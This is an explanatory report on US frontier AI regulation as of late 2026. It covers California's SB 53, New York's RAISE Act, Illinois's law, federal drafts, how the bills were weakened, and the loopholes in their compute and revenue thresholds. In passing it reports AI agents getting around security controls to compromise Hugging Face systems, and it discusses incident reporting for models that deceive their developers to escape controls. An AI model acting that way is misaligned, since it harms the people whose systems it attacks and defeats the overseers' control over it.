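# Regulatory loopholes for AI companies and the limits of voluntary commitments in US AI policy

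## How AI developers are regulated in the United States

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute on the safety of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and, increasingly, software agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The handful of companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, instead work under a few state statutes, general laws written with other products in mind, and voluntary commitments to the federal government. What a developer has to do depends on which of these apply to it.

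### Who can bind a developer

Congress has the broadest power to regulate AI developers. A federal statute can require every company in the country to test its models, report accidents or hold a license, and it overrides any conflicting state law. There are dozens of bills across both chambers to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would write existing federal AI programs into statute and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By September, Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would place a duty of care on AI firms (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm),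 let the government block unsafe models, and also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) noted in December that neither draft had become law and that nobody had formally introduced the House one. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse and President Trump as opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's proposals, and that consensus was "elusive". Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, with control beginning in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to survive that change but thinks a federal standard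 could result from it.

A president can act faster than Congress but with less force. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on a private company only through a power that Congress has already given to an agency. President Biden's order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defense, to demand reports from companies training very large models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. An executive order also cannot repeal a state law. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws directed Justice Department lawyers to challenge them in court, and a state law stays in force until a judge or Congress removes it. Presidents can also use persuasion, which produced both the companies' commitments of 2023 and the White House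 accord of September 2026.

Federal agencies enforce existing statutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, can pursue any company, including an AI developer, for unfair or deceptive business practices such as misleading customers. But this power covers conduct in the market and does not make anyone responsible for approving a model before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with the companies that built them. When asked about misuse of AI in September 2026, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball noted that he did not mention the FTC.

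States have a general power to legislate for their residents' safety, and three have used it to regulate the largest AI developers. California was first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act also authorizes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois was third, and its law also starts to apply in January 2027. From 2028 it will require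 a yearly independent audit of each large developer, which the other two laws do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the resulting state laws. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, see an "emerging patchwork". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm DWT, calls the California, New York and Illinois statutes a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers run the same models in those states as everywhere else. DWT's description fits these three laws better. They share their main definitions, and where they differ, a company can usually comply with all three by following the strictest. For example, New York and Illinois require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The Trump administration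 has strongly opposed state laws of this kind. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said when he signed his state's law that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation, but that many of them "are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

People and companies harmed by an AI system can sue for compensation under ordinary law, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to take care. How well this works for AI is still unclear. In 2026 hundreds of AI agents got around security controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident, and the plaintiffs rely partly on a California computer-crime statute that long predates such agents. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share offering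 that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and pointed to the uncertainty over which laws apply. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, puts "robust legal liability" first among the remedies for AI's harms, as a complement to regulation.

### Terms

A rule is a legal requirement that an official or a court can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires, with no stated penalty for breaking it.

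AI companies' safety frameworks are partly voluntary and partly required by law. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, including which dangerous abilities it tests for, what it does if it finds them, and how it protects its models from theft. The big developers began writing these policies voluntarily. Lawmakers acknowledged this in the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and added that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The act therefore requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. It lists ten topics that a framework must address but leaves most of the contents to the developer, including what level of risk is acceptable.

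A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model. SB 53 defines the term more precisely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training as well as the first. Ten thousand processors, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about four months to reach it. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the most extensive duties.

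A loophole is a feature of a rule, intended or not, that lets the kind of conduct the rule targets escape its duties or penalties. Many loopholes are compromises that legislators made knowingly, such as the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the same findings that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

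Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from legislating on a subject, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one and is therefore preempted. A federal statute can override a state's rule without replacing it with an equivalent.

### The five links of an oversight rule

For a rule to change what a developer does, five things have to hold together:

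1. The rule covers the developer.
2. The developer has to disclose the event that matters.
3. A standard applies to what the developer did.
4. A breach of the standard has a consequence.
5. No other law displaces the rule.

A gap at any one link is enough for an AI developer to escape regulation, just as it is for a driver to escape a speed limit. If a town exempts cars more than thirty years old from the limit outside a school, their drivers can pass at any speed. Better cameras and heavier fines won't help, because the limit never applied to those drivers. The other links can fail just as completely. Without cameras or patrols, nobody learns who was speeding. If the sign asks for "reasonable" speed, drivers judge for themselves, and if there is no fine, compliance is voluntary. If the state takes over the road and cancels the town's limits, nothing else the town got right matters.

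Coverage under California's SB 53 depends on compute and revenue thresholds. The California Legislature's text requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a channel for sending the office confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The act mostly holds developers to their own frameworks, but it also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's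 contract with a federal body.

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents, just as larger developers must. But the act's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to report.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies announce voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
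- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: The California Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047, by the dates on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).
- 29 September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
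- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
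- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release their House draft, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- 6 July 2026: Pritzker signs the Illinois law.
- 14 September 2026: News of the Senate draft becomes public.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House accord, which Trump calls "morally binding" in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).
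- 30 September 2026: Newsom signs more AI laws and an executive order, announced in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress.
- 18 November 2026: California publishes its next steps on mandatory safety standards, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
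- December 2026: The House draft is still a discussion draft.

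## How AI safety bills were weakened before they became law

Early drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were stricter than the current laws. The drafts are public, so anyone can compare them with the laws to see which duties were removed. Letters from trade groups also show who wanted several of the California cuts.

### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have governed how developers build and release their models, whereas SB 53 mostly governs what they publish and report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, summarizes the earlier bill.

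SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, and the attorney general could have demanded unredacted copies of their records. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the bill's scope. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

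For a first offense, the bill capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for a repeat offense, at 30%. Since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million, these caps would have started at roughly $10 million and $30 million. A developer risked these fines if its model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

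In his veto message, which the committee quotes at length, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that by covering only the most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted evidence-based rules that kept pace with the technology. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors". In the quoted passages, he does not object to audits, the shutdown requirement or the size of the fines.

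### SB 53 between July and September 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of outside experts, led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation, and Wiener based SB 53 on that advice. In July, Wiener agreed to committee amendments that made the bill stricter, including yearly independent audits from 2030. The committee argued that companies, like students allowed to "grade their own exams," could not be expected to assess themselves with complete honesty.

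On 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted, new amendments removed the audits and much else from the bill. The second *SB 53* (2025) analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 11 September, lists the cuts and gives their purpose as "to address opposition concerns".

The table below compares the July text with the version the California Legislature passed. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

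| Subject | July 2025 text | Act as passed | What a developer may now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | From $10,000 for a minor, unknowing breach to $10 million for a repeated, knowing breach that endangers life | $1 million for any breach, depending on severity | Nothing new, but repeating the gravest breach costs at most a tenth as much |
| Stolen or altered model weights | Report every case | Report only if someone dies or is injured | Keep a theft from the state if it has injured nobody |
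| Loss of control of a model | Report if it causes death, injury or property loss | Report only death or injury | Leave out most incidents that only damage property |
| Model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test | Report every case | Report only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Decide that a case is not serious enough to report |
| Model reaches a danger threshold the developer has set | Report the first time | No incident report | Cross its own threshold without alerting the state at that point |
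| False or misleading statements about risk | Banned if material | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable | Make an honest, reasonable mistake without liability |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors, advisers and outside firms that work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Use a contract to stop an outside tester from going to the attorney general, as far as this act is concerned |
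| Risk assessments of internal use | Published, with redactions | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | Keep the findings from the public |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Check its own compliance |
| Revenue at which the fullest duties begin | $100 million | $500 million | With revenue in between, operate without a published safety framework |
| City and county rules | Not addressed | Overridden if adopted since 1 January 2025 | Ignore a local rule on catastrophic risk from frontier models |

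For most violations, the act set a higher maximum fine than the July text. The committee's summary describes a cut from $10 million to $1 million, but that is true only of the worst repeat offenses. Under the July text, a first knowing violation that endangered life already had a ceiling of $1 million. The fine for a late report that endangered nobody was at most $10,000, and the developer could avoid it by fixing the problem within 30 days. The act has no such grace period, and its $1 million ceiling applies to paperwork violations too.

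The whistleblower change affects employees as well as contractors. The July text would have protected an engineer with no safety duties who reported a catastrophic risk. Under the act, that engineer has only the protection of older state law, which covers reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law.

The committee's list gave less attention to changes in the definition of catastrophic risk, which nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on. The July definition included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the act counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group directs a model through an attack that causes $2 billion in damage, the attack seems to fall outside that clause. The July text also counted the combined harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the act counts only the harm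 from a single incident. A hundred related attacks that cost $20 million each would therefore probably not reach the act's $1 billion threshold.

Some changes strengthened the bill. The July text did not cover developers with revenue below $100 million, but the act requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report on each new model. It also requires large developers to "comply with" their safety frameworks, while the July text required them only to write, implement and publish them. The act also kept a July amendment that lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

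### Who asked for the California changes

The California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups wrote to the committee about the early July version of the bill, and they got much of what they asked for. They objected to the words "assist in a cyberattack" and to counting a course of conduct as well as a single incident, and the act omits both. They asked for an exception for information that is already publicly available, and the act includes one. They also compared describing security practices in detail to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. The July text required frameworks to describe their subjects "in specific detail", and the act drops those words.

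The groups asked for the ban on false statements to cover only intentional, or at least reckless, falsehoods. They got only part of what they wanted. The act exempts false statements that are both honest and reasonable, but a developer can still be penalized for a careless one.

The legislature removed contractors from the bill altogether, which went further than the trade groups had requested in their letter. The groups did not want the bill to call contractors "employees", because they feared confusion over workers' legal status. But they suggested a new term, "covered person", that would have protected both employees and contractors.

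The groups also lost some arguments. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but the final bill gave them none. They wanted the bill to cover models based on risk instead of the developer's size, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom's working group had also warned about thresholds based on company size. The legislature instead raised the revenue threshold fivefold.

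It is unclear who asked for the audit clause to be removed. The groups' July letter was about a draft that did not yet include the clause, and it had been removed by the time they wrote again in September.

Anthropic was not among SB 53's listed supporters in July, but it was by September. In its letter, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The narrower bill had thus gained the support of a company it would regulate, but the main trade groups still opposed it or demanded further amendments. The committee noted, however, that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

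### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

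The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole article that the legislature had passed and replaces it with a new one, much of it copied word for word from SB 53.

The biggest loss was a ban on dangerous releases. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original bill barred a large developer from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban. Under the final act, a developer that finds such a risk may still release the model if it follows its own framework and publishes a summary of its assessment.

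The original bill also set a standard for the safety protocol. The earlier text on the New York State Senate's website called for protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorized access and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. The final act requires developers to describe their security practices but doesn't specify how good these must be.

The maximum fines in the New York bill fell by 90%. An earlier print set them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, according to the California committee. The final figures are $1 million and $3 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

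Besides a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, New York kept some duties that California lacks. Large developers must file disclosure statements and help pay for the office that oversees them. They also need that office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, while in California they can set any "reasonable" schedule themselves. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required safety frameworks as identical. The list of topics is the same, but in New York a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, and in California only how it "approaches" it.

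Hochul's complaint about vague wording is fair for the release ban. A developer could not have known what level of risk a court would find unreasonable, and there is no settled method for measuring the chance that a model will help kill 100 people. But vague wording does not justify cutting the fines by 90%.

The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, blamed lobbying. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, their New York State Senate announcement, says technology lobbyists and venture capitalists "spent millions" trying to kill the bill or weaken its safety requirements. This is the sponsors' account of their opponents, and it doesn't link any of the spending to a particular clause.

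### Which cuts reduced costs

The best argument for narrowing these bills is that stricter ones might not have become law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after it passed both houses, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to change it. Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to show that "safety does not stifle success".

That justifies making some concessions, but it doesn't show that these clauses had to be removed. Newsom's quoted objections to SB 1047 would not have ruled out audits or protection for contractors. Illinois's governor has since signed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028, two years earlier than SB 53's July text would have required them.

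Supporters of light regulation also point out that the science is uncertain. The committee quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which says that early rules may turn out to be useless but that waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer disclosure to a ban on releases. It is also a reason to collect more incident reports, since they provide some of the evidence that legislators lack. A stolen model or a model that deceives its developer is worth reporting even if no one has been hurt yet.

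The industry's main complaint is cost. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, said the July text would make developers spend time and money on speculative risks, which would burden startups most. The burden looks small for the largest companies. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) estimates that the law will cost the state's Justice Department about $2 million a year, but its fiscal section has no estimate for companies.

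Some of the cuts clearly saved companies money. A developer with $200 million in revenue no longer has to write and maintain a safety framework. Large developers avoid paying for yearly audits, although those costs would not have begun until 2030. Overriding local rules spares companies from following different rules in each city, and does the public little harm as long as the state's own rules are adequate.

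Other cuts barely reduced the burden on developers. A large developer still has to send Cal OES summaries of its assessments of internal use, so keeping those summaries off its website saves no work. The July text already allowed developers to redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety, which addressed the trade groups' security argument for confidentiality. An incident report consists of a date, a reason and "a short and plain statement", and the public has no right to see it. Protecting contractors burdens a company only if it wants to silence or punish one. A $10 million fine for repeatedly and knowingly endangering lives is no burden on a company that obeys the law. These changes mainly reduced what outsiders can learn about a developer, or the fines it faces for serious misconduct.

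Requiring developers to report only serious cases of deception is easier to defend. Models may mislead their developers in many trivial ways, and reporting every case could make the serious ones hard to find. But under this limit the developer decides, at least at first, whether its own model's behavior counts as serious.

One cut to SB 53 conflicted with a reason Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047, that any framework must keep pace with the technology. The July text of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The trade groups objected to giving one official that much power over who the law covers. Under the act, the state's Department of Technology instead sends the Legislature recommendations each year, and the thresholds change only if legislators pass another bill.

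## Which developers and models the rules cover

What SB 53 requires of a company currently depends mostly on two thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act now uses both, and the House's three-year preemption draft reportedly uses the same compute threshold. Under SB 53, the compute threshold determines which companies have duties and which of their models most of those duties apply to. SB 53 can therefore fully cover a company but exclude its newest model from most duties if that model falls below the compute threshold.

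### Applying the tests

The definitions are in the act's opening sections, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. To find out whether it is a frontier developer, a company has to answer three questions about each model:

1. Is the model a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses? A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins is not, however much compute it took.
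2. Did training take more than 10^26 operations? The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task) or other material modification.
3. Did the company itself use that much compute on the model, or does it intend to?

The act refers to anyone who "has trained" such a model, so a company that crosses the threshold once appears to remain a frontier developer even if all its later models fall below it.

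Without the clause that counts later modifications, a developer could stay below the threshold by stopping the main run at 9 x 10^25 operations and calling the rest of the training something else. Suppose a developer uses 6 x 10^25 operations on a model, 3 x 10^25 on an upgrade and 2 x 10^25 on a second upgrade. On the natural reading, the first two versions are below the threshold and the third, at a total of 1.1 x 10^26, is a frontier model.

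The act doesn't specify whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate training text for one model with another. It also counts all operations equally, regardless of their precision. Chips perform 8-bit operations much faster than the more precise 16-bit ones, so two developers that rent the same machines for the same number of days can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

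New York's act (New York State Senate, 2026) covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities, which California's text does not mention.

### Estimating a model's compute

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it with a rule of thumb:

compute = 6 x parameters x training tokens

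Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters.

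Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

6 x (5 x 10^11) x (3.3 x 10^13) = 9.9 x 10^25 operations

That is just under the threshold. Training on one trillion more tokens would bring the total to 1.02 x 10^26 and make the model a frontier model. Since SB 53 also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, a developer whose main run ended at 9.9 x 10^25 could do almost no further training without exceeding the threshold.

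### Models below the threshold

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the article's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" and adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning.

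The news changed some outside estimates. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess about one generation of Claude Opus models. The old guess was 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which the formula converts to about 3 x 10^26 operations. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7.3 x 10^25 operations. The estimate fell from three times the threshold to below it because of one sentence from the developer, and outsiders still can't check it.

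"Most" implies that some Claude models crossed the threshold, and Nesov guesses that the stronger Mythos and Fable models were among them. A single such model makes Anthropic a frontier developer, but few of the act's duties extend to the company's smaller models, as the table shows.

| Duty under SB 53 | Large developer, model above 10^26 | Large developer, model below 10^26 | Smaller frontier developer, model above 10^26 |
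|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover the model | Need not cover the model | None |
| Report on release | Full, with summaries of risk assessments | None | Basic facts, such as intended uses and languages |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report | Encouraged to report | Must report, but faces no fine |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Must send to Cal OES | None | None |
| Keeping its own framework | Must comply | Unsettled | None |
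| False statements about risk | Banned | Partly unsettled | Banned, but with no fine |
| Whistleblower protection for safety staff | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The act's whistleblower protection covers more models than its other duties do because it applies to foundation models, with no compute threshold. A safety employee of a frontier developer can report a catastrophic danger from any foundation model.

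The framework entry is unsettled because the act's wording supports two readings. Suppose a company's framework promises safety tests for every model it releases, and the company skips them for a model below the threshold. The penalty clause covers any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and makes no exception for smaller models. However, the act requires a framework only for frontier models, and it defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. The company could argue that its promise to test smaller models was voluntary, and a court would have to decide.

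The same definition limits the ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk, so the ban seems not to cover smaller models. A separate clause bans false claims about complying with the framework and doesn't mention frontier models, so a developer that falsely said it had tested a smaller model under its framework would probably break the law. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues warn developers in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that California's False Advertising Law may also apply to the frameworks they publish.

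The most serious of these gaps is in incident reporting. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may also have excluded it. But even if a model below the threshold caused a catastrophe, its developer would have no duty under the act to report it.

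### How better training methods erode a fixed threshold

The threshold stays still while training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, which means that a developer needs about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today:

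- after one year, 10^26 / 6 = about 1.7 x 10^25 operations
- after two years, 10^26 / 36 = about 2.8 x 10^24 operations

Two years after a model is trained with compute just above SB 53's threshold, another company could match it with less than 3% of that compute. If that company had never trained a larger model, SB 53 would not apply to it at all.

The sixfold figure could be too low or too high. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute also lowers loss, so this doesn't give a new yearly factor, but it suggests that progress has sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*,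 however, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. A gain measured on the largest runs would then overstate how cheaply a small developer can catch up.

How much the erosion matters depends on what the law is for. The findings in SB 53 describe a law meant to track "the very most advanced" systems. For that purpose, it matters little if last year's capabilities fall below the threshold. It matters more if the law is meant to prevent dangerous uses, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous two years later, when many more companies can afford to train one. Kaplan's disclosure is a problem for both purposes, because some of the models below the threshold were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

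### Distilled, modified and purchased models

A developer can also get below the threshold through distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one to give it similar abilities. A distilled model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 6.3 x 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature first passed it, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended act dropped that clause, and SB 53 never had an explicit one, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. A developer might have to count the larger model's compute if the small model began as a cut-down copy of it, since that looks like a modification. If the small model was trained from scratch, the text gives little reason to count it.

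The amendment also widened New York's coverage by removing a cost test. The original bill covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. On processors that each perform a million billion operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million processor-hours, so a developer paying less than about $3.60 per processor-hour would have been exempt for a run of that size. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test exempts more models.

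A company that modifies someone else's model is mostly outside both laws. Suppose a firm downloads an open model trained with 2 x 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 to remove its safety training. The modified model is as capable as the original, but the firm is not a frontier developer because it used fewer than 10^26 operations itself. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise reads New York's act as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

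The original developer keeps its own duties. SB 53 makes no exception for open models, although federal testing excludes them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, in which she expected developers to file some incident reports on models that unrelated companies had modified, but allowed them to explain what they did not know. Developers often won't know much, because they can't see what happens to a model on other people's computers.

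The rules are less clear about who is responsible after a model is sold. Under New York's original bill, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the seller's responsibilities. The amended act requires a new disclosure statement when a model's ownership changes, but it has no rule transferring the other duties. Both states define a developer as someone who trained a model, so a buyer that has never trained one of that size appears to have none of those duties.

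### Revenue and affiliates

The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI, so a supermarket chain with sales of $10 billion would become a large frontier developer on the day it began training its first frontier model. Investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would not qualify. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a startup whose sales pass $500 million in March 2027 would not face the fullest duties until January 2028.

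Morrison Foerster says New York's switch to a revenue test narrowed the group of developers with the fullest duties. The original bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, which would have included the laboratory with no sales. Revenue is a better measure than spending of whether a developer can pay for compliance, but a worse measure of what it can build.

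The revenue of a developer's affiliates also counts. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through other companies. A large technology company therefore can't avoid the revenue test by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. But a large investor that doesn't control the developer is not an affiliate, and neither act defines how much influence amounts to control.

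Both acts add up affiliates' revenue but have no such rule for compute. If one subsidiary trained a model with 9 x 10^25 operations and a sister company added 2 x 10^25, the model's total would exceed the threshold, but neither company would have exceeded it alone. A court might treat the two as one developer, but the text does not require it to.

### The case for compute and the alternatives

A developer has to reserve processors before training starts, so it knows in advance roughly how many operations it will use and can prepare its framework and reports in time. Counting operations costs almost nothing, and unlike the result of a safety test, the count doesn't depend on how hard anyone looked for problems. A compute threshold also spares nearly all universities and startups the expense of working out whether the law covers them. If Nesov is right that Anthropic's strongest models are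 still above 10^26 operations, the threshold still covers the models that most need watching.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers' models, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. At a sixfold yearly gain, the tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress, after which the same problem would return.

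David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold, which Anthropic has put in a draft federal bill. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he says the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He also argues that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days after Sacks made that comparison, Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had used less than a tenth of the compute Sacks attributes to leading models, which weakens his argument.

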